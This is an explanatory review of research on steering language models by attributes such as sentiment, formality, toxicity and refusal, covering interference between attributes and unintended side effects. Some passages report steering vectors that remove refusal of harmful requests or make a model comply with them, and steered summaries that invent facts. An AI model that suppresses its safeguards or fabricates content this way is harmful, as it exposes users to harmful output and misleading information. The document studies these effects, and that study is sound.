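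LingGen's error was 1.08, the lowest in the comparison. Text with average values for every attribute would score about 1.00, so control over some of the 40 attributes must have been poor. LingGen controlled length well, missing the target word count by 1.8 words on average, compared with 14 for the uncontrolled model, 10 for the prompted Llama and 51 for PPLM. The texts were no longer than 100 tokens, and LingGen had seen numerical targets throughout training.

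### Two styles in one prompt

Prompting is a useful baseline because it uses no vectors or classifiers that could interfere with each other. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked three instruction-following models to write at five levels of a style, from 0 to 4. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 compared the five texts in pairs, and the researchers used the results to rank them. They calculated the rank correlation between this order and the requested one. A correlation of 1 means the two orders matched exactly, and 0 means they were unrelated.

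The test was repeated with a second style held at a fixed level. The table shows the correlations for story writing, first with one style and then with two.

| Style measured | Style added | Llama-11B | Gemma-12B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | persuasiveness | 0.81 → 0.36 | 0.95 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Persuasiveness | humour | 0.80 → 0.59 | 0.97 → 0.69 | 0.93 → 0.85 |
| Clarity | politeness | 0.45 → −0.01 | 0.92 → 0.35 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
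| Politeness | clarity | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 0.96 → 0.95 |
| Formality | assertiveness | 0.93 → 0.77 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| Assertiveness | formality | 0.67 → 0.51 | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.97 → 0.91 |

Every correlation fell, even though Labroo and colleagues had chosen pairs of styles that should be independent. Control over humour fell by more than half on Llama but hardly at all on Qwen. The loss can also be unequal within a pair. On Qwen, adding politeness reduced control over clarity by 0.15, but adding clarity reduced control over politeness by only 0.01.

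The kind of text also mattered. When Qwen turned structured data into prose, its correlation for humour fell from 0.90 to 0.84, three times the drop in stories. This may be because a list of facts leaves less room for jokes than a story does.

### Method, model or pair

Average scores varied with the method, from 43 to 82.5, even though Gurgurov and colleagues used the same models and attribute pairs for every method. Part of this difference comes from the training texts, since only the gates trained together or in sequence had learned from examples of each combination.

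The loss also depends on the model. With the same story prompts, correlation fell by an average of 0.26 for Llama, 0.20 for Gemma and 0.06 for Qwen across the six styles. Model size may explain why prompting Llama 2 70B for sentiment and topic together worked almost as well as prompting for each alone, while the 7-billion-parameter version lost 18 points on emotion, but those tests also used different attributes.

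Interference depends on which attributes are combined. Gemma's correlation for clarity fell by 0.57 when politeness was added, but its correlation for formality fell by only 0.04 when assertiveness was added. Interference between the same two attributes can also vary with the layer and the model. The angle between two steering vectors changes from layer to layer, and Qwen handled clarity and politeness much better than Gemma did.

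Some apparent interference between attributes may come from the texts used to find their directions. Ogasawara and colleagues plotted the texts they had used for warmth and sycophancy, and hardly any were warm without being sycophantic. Changing the coordinates cannot supply the missing examples, but a prompt set with equal numbers of every combination, like the one proposed for sentiment, topic and length, would at least include examples of the combination the user requests.

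## Measurements of unintended changes to other attributes

Steering one attribute can unintentionally change others. Scoring the requested attributes reveals any interference between them, but researchers find side effects only if they also measure other attributes. These effects vary widely in size. In one model, steering towards positive sentiment raised a formality score from 58% to 95%, while in a study of summaries, steering sentiment barely changed toxicity.

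### Fewer mentions of minority groups

Xu and colleagues tested whether their 2022 detoxification method changed how often a model used words from a list of terms that refer to minority groups. Steering lowered the rate from 0.030% to 0.014% on story prompts and from 0.151% to 0.082% on toxic prompts. With PPLM the rates were 0.000% and 0.048%, so PPLM removed more of the mentions even though it removed less of the toxicity.

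It isn't clear what these percentages count. The paper describes them as the share of texts with at least one listed word, but 0.030% of the 5,000 story texts would be 1.5 texts. They may be shares of words, or come from a larger set of texts. The fall could be chance if the counts are only a handful of texts, but it almost certainly isn't if they are hundreds of words. Some of the mentions lost on toxic prompts were presumably insults, which the method is supposed to remove, and a word list doesn't separate insults from neutral mentions.

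In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) had already found the problem in earlier detoxification methods. They gave detoxified models openings in African-American English and openings that mention minority groups, then measured the quality of the continuations with automatic scores and human raters. Detoxification made the models less useful for this kind of text. The researchers blame spurious correlations in the toxicity datasets. For example, toxic comments often target minority groups, so the names of those groups can become a sign of toxicity even in harmless text.

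The DExperts formula shows how this causes damage. Suppose "Muslim" makes up 6 of every 100,000 words in toxic comments and 2 of every 100,000 in the rest. If the expert and anti-expert learned only these rates, steering would divide the word's probability by 3 at $\alpha=1$ and by 9 at $\alpha=2$, even in a story about a wedding. The expert and anti-expert cancel out only for words that are equally common in both sets of comments.

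The 2022 method uses no labelled comments, so the correlation probably came from its prompts. GPT-2's unsteered text mentioned minority groups five times as often after toxic prompts as after story prompts. The toxic copy was trained on the text that followed toxic prompts, so it may well have learned both to insult people and to write about these groups. Inverting its predictions would then suppress both.

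Counting names is also incomplete, because a model could keep mentioning a group while getting worse at its dialect. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) distinguishes a model's ability to handle text about different groups (topic coverage) from its ability to handle text by them (dialect coverage). It uses sentences about people of different genders and ethnic backgrounds for topic coverage and a collection of tweets for dialect coverage.

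### The same fault in sentiment and topic control

A sentiment guide could have the same fault, as in the earlier example of negative prompts that mostly concern crime. If the negative examples often mention hospitals, the guide will steer the text away from hospitals, even when the user wants a cheerful account of a recovery. Similarly, a topic guide trained on sport mainly through articles about men's teams would add mentions of men as well as sport.

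These examples are hypothetical, but the fault would be easy to overlook because a single cheerful text can reasonably leave out a hospital or a minority group. Detecting the loss requires counting mentions over many texts, which the sentiment and topic experiments described earlier did not do.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases from earlier work on activation steering. A vector for happiness could make a model comply with harmful requests, and steering with a feature for awareness of gender bias made age bias worse. The paper argues that a single steering vector often combines several concepts.

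To address this, the researchers split the vector into components so that they can remove the unwanted ones. They match each activation from text that has the attribute to the most similar activation from text that lacks it, and subtract one from the other. They then use a small sparse autoencoder to split these differences into component directions, and another language model to identify what each component does by comparing steered and unsteered answers. In one experiment, a vector built from unsafe answers contained components related to rejecting requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. The method should help less when the training texts rarely show one concept without the other, as with warmth and sycophancy.

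### Harm and benefit in *SteeringSafety*

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured side effects on a much larger scale in *SteeringSafety*. They call it entanglement when changing one safety-related behaviour also changes others. Their three main models were the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They steered each model to stop refusing harmful requests, make fewer false or unsupported statements (hallucinations), or show less social bias, and scored it on 18 datasets.

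They compared five ways of steering activations. Three add a vector, while the other two find a direction and either remove the activation's component along it or shift that component to a typical value. If $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y'_d$ the score afterwards, the entanglement over the $n$ datasets outside the target area is

$$\text{Entanglement}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_d\left(y'_d-y_d\right)^2}$$

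The table gives this figure in percentage points, averaged over models and methods. The percentage in brackets is the harmful share of the squared changes.

| Area affected | Steering against refusal | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
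| Social behaviour | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |
| Honesty | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |

Social behaviour, which covers faults such as flattering the user or posing as a person, suffered most, and reasoning hardly changed.

Siu and colleagues examined 990 off-target changes, leaving out political views because neither direction counts as harmful there. Of these, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Harmful changes outnumbered beneficial ones by only three to two but made up 84.3% of the total squared change.

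The difference arises because squaring gives large changes far more weight than small ones. If three scores get worse by 2, 3 and 9 points and two improve by 3 points each, the squares of the harmful changes add up to 94 and those of the beneficial changes to 18, so harm accounts for 84% of the total. Without the 9-point change, harm would account for 42%. Some of the small changes are probably due to chance, since the tests of social behaviour have only about 110 prompts each and one different answer moves a score by 0.9 points. Chance changes should be harmful about as often as beneficial, so they bring the two counts closer together but add little to the sums of squares.

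The real total also depends heavily on a few large effects. By the table's figures, the effect of refusal steering on social behaviour accounts for more than a third of it, and the harmful share would be 76% without that entry. Harm elsewhere may be unsurprising for refusal steering, which removes a safeguard on purpose, but the share is still about 79% when we exclude refusal steering altogether. Trying to make a model safer in one respect therefore tended to make it worse in others.

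The direction of a side effect can differ between models. Steering against hallucination moved political views by as much as 25 points to the right in one case and 28 to the left in another. When Siu and colleagues looked for a valid answer in the text, about two thirds of the responses from steered Llama models had none, so they compared the probabilities of the two options instead. Otherwise, a failure to follow the answer format could have looked like a change in political views.

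They also tested two ways to limit unintended changes. Their standard procedure rejects any setting that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1. Without this limit, steering against refusal and hallucination worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled. The other method steers only when the activations for a prompt pass a similarity test. For refusal, this was as effective as steering without the limit, and entanglement stayed close to its level under the standard procedure. It worked poorly for bias because the bias prompts were so similar to ordinary instructions that the method steered when it shouldn't have.

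### Formality while steering sentiment

None of the *SteeringSafety* tests steered sentiment, topic or length. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) steered sentiment and measured changes in topic and formality. They used diffusion language models, which start from masked or scrambled text and refine all positions together over many steps, rather than writing from left to right.

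Zhou and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on four such models and ranked the features by how strongly they differed between positive and negative film reviews. They then steered towards positive sentiment using 1 to 50 features. The table shows classifier scores, in percent, for positive sentiment followed by formality.

| Features changed | SEDD | MDLM | DREAM | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
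| None | 29.0 / 57.7 | 25.5 / 53.3 | 57.7 / 73.5 | 69.1 / 77.8 |
| 1 | 29.0 / 61.5 | 41.5 / 51.0 | 69.5 / 82.5 | 73.5 / 81.5 |
| 5 | 53.5 / 77.5 | 65.0 / 46.0 | 78.0 / 85.0 | 75.0 / 83.5 |
| 20 | 71.5 / 90.0 | 84.0 / 55.5 | 82.5 / 92.5 | 80.0 / 82.0 |
| 50 | 88.5 / 94.5 | 92.0 / 67.0 | 89.5 / 91.5 | 78.0 / 84.5 |

In SEDD, formality rose by 37 points while sentiment rose by 60. The score for sport, the tracked topic, changed by at most about 10 points in any model.

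Zhou and colleagues explain that lower-ranked features increasingly encode other attributes that go along with sentiment. This fits MDLM well, since its formality hardly changed with 20 features and rose by more than 11 points with the next 30. It fits SEDD less well, since with only two features its formality had risen about 9 points, as much as its sentiment. Zhou and colleagues chose 20 features and call the interference at that point modest, but for SEDD it was already 32 points.

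Most of SEDD's formality shift probably comes from the way the model stores sentiment, though damaged text could also have misled the classifier. Zhou and colleagues suggest that positive texts might be more formal on average, and the classifier might also mistake a positive tone for a formal one. But either effect should have raised MDLM's formality too, because the two models differ only in their training objective and the same classifier scored both. With 20 features, MDLM's sentiment score rose by 58 points and its formality by 2.

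A more direct test, based on Bayes' rule, would compare the steered texts with the positive texts in a large unsteered sample. If the unsteered positive texts had an average formality of 65%, about 7 of SEDD's 37 points would reflect a natural correlation and the other 30 would be a side effect. Zhou and colleagues already sort unsteered texts by attribute for another analysis, so they could have run this test with little extra work. It wouldn't show whether the classifier's formality score depends on sentiment, because the same classifier would score both sets. Rewriting a few dozen texts to change only their sentiment, then scoring their formality again, would check for that. Human ratings would also help, given how much classifiers can disagree.

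*Steering Without Breaking* tries to limit unintended changes by concentrating the steering on the refinement steps where the target attribute is forming. A constant push keeps disturbing the text after the attribute has settled, and attributes settle at different times. In MDLM, topic features reached half their total growth after 2% of the steps, while sentiment features took 23%. Scheduling the push this way reduced the largest average shift in other attributes on MDLM from 57 points to 33. Zhou and colleagues write that the schedule consistently reduces interference, but on the other three models its advantage was smaller or the constant push did better.

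### The cost in summaries

Summaries are a useful test because readers can compare them with the originals. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) steered the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers, using 13 models from three families. For each attribute, the study built an average-difference vector from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in that attribute, and added the vector at strengths between −5 and 5.

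The table shows average scores for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 on news articles. Higher readability scores mean more complex text, and positive strengths make the text simpler.

| Property | Strength −2 | Strength −1 | Prompt against | Neutral prompt | Prompt in favour | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
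| Readability | 6.69 | 6.52 | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At a strength of 1, steering had about as much effect as a prompt. At a strength of 2, it had a much larger effect on topic and sentiment, while the simplified text became slightly more complex again. On larger models, prompts and steering vectors were about equally effective, and prompts hardly affected quality.

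As the summaries deteriorated above a strength of about 2 in either direction, the models first invented facts that suited the requested attribute, then repeated words associated with it, much as in attribute collapse. Invention was more common with sentiment than with readability, which makes sense because simpler wording can report the same events. An article about a lost match offers little material for a happy summary, so at high strength a model may change the result. The usual quality scores measure overlap with a reference summary and could easily fail to reflect this, since replacing "lost" with "won" changes only one word.

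Adding toxicity degraded the summaries more than adding any other attribute. The models produced little toxic text until the strength exceeded 2, probably because of their safety training. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the overlap with reference summaries held steady up to a strength of 1.5 for sentiment but fell substantially beyond 1 for toxicity.

Braun and colleagues also checked whether each steering vector changed properties other than its target. Generally it didn't, but on the largest Qwen model, steering towards toxicity made the summaries more negative, while steering sentiment did not noticeably change toxicity. Overlap in meaning would produce this asymmetry, because toxic text is nearly always negative, but most negative text, such as a report of a flood, is not toxic. No steering method could or should separate the two completely. Part of the shift could also come from the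 sentiment classifiers, if they rate otherwise friendly sentences as negative because of rude words.

The contrast with SEDD may be partly due to the training texts. Braun and colleagues used pairs of texts designed to differ only in the target attribute, while Zhou and colleagues took their sentiment features from ordinary film reviews, which can differ in many other ways. The models and tasks were also very different, so this is only a guess, but it would be easy to test.

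In summarisation, the most practical remedy was to combine a vector with a prompt. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the combination shifted average sentiment by about 0.5 at a strength of 0.5, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift. The lower strength is well below the point where models start to invent facts.

### Dual steering

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more mathematical remedy. It applies to the last step of a language model, which computes the logit of each token $y$ as $\lambda^{\top}\gamma_y$, where $\lambda$ is a vector for the text so far and $\gamma_y$ is a vector for the token. Ordinary steering adds a multiple $t\beta$ of a direction $\beta$ to $\lambda$, which changes each logit by $t\,\beta^{\top}\gamma_y$.

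Steering a model from negative to positive sentiment can make unrelated words more likely partway through the shift. Suppose a review has reached "The film was", and the model gives "awful" a probability of 0.594, "long" 0.400 and "superb" 0.006. Steering towards positive sentiment lowers the logit of "awful", raises that of "superb" by the same amount and leaves that of "long" unchanged. When "awful" and "superb" become equally likely, each has a probability of only 0.115, and "long" has risen to 0.77, so the review is more likely to mention the film's length.

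Dual steering moves the average token vector instead:

$$\phi(\lambda)=\sum_y P(y\mid\lambda)\,\gamma_y,\qquad \phi(\lambda_t)=\phi(\lambda_0)+t\beta$$

If "awful" and "superb" point in opposite directions along $\beta$ and "long" is perpendicular to both, the probability of "long" stays at 0.400 throughout, and "superb" gains all the probability that "awful" loses.

Park and colleagues prove a more general result. Among all vectors $\lambda$ for which a probe with direction $\beta$ gives the same desired score, any vector that keeps the next-token distribution closest to the original, as measured by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\lambda_0}\,\|\,P_\lambda)$, lies on the dual steering path. Such a vector also preserves the off-target probabilities best, provided that words consist of neutral words such as "friend" and pairs that differ only in the target concept, such as "father" and "mother", and that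 steering divides the probability in the same proportion within every pair.

A program can't set $\phi$ directly, because some values correspond to no possible distribution. It therefore takes many small steps in a direction $v$ that solves

$$\left(\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma\mid\lambda]+\alpha I\right)v=\beta$$

The covariance describes how the token vectors vary under the current probabilities. If one token has nearly all the probability, the vectors barely vary, and the small term $\alpha I$ keeps the equation solvable.

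Park and colleagues compared dual steering with ordinary steering on next-word predictions from Gemma 3 4B, with changes such as "maintain" to "maintains" and English to French, and on a model that matches images with captions. Dual steering generally kept the off-target probabilities and their ranking closer to the original. With one type of average-difference vector, ordinary steering also preserved the probabilities well for several concepts, though the ranking could still shift.

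The dual steering experiments did not test sentiment, topic or length, or generate whole texts. The theory does not cover earlier layers, where many steering methods act. The guarantee also depends on a probe that responds only to the target concept. If a toxicity probe scores the names of minority groups as toxic, those names count as part of the target, and dual steering will suppress them too.
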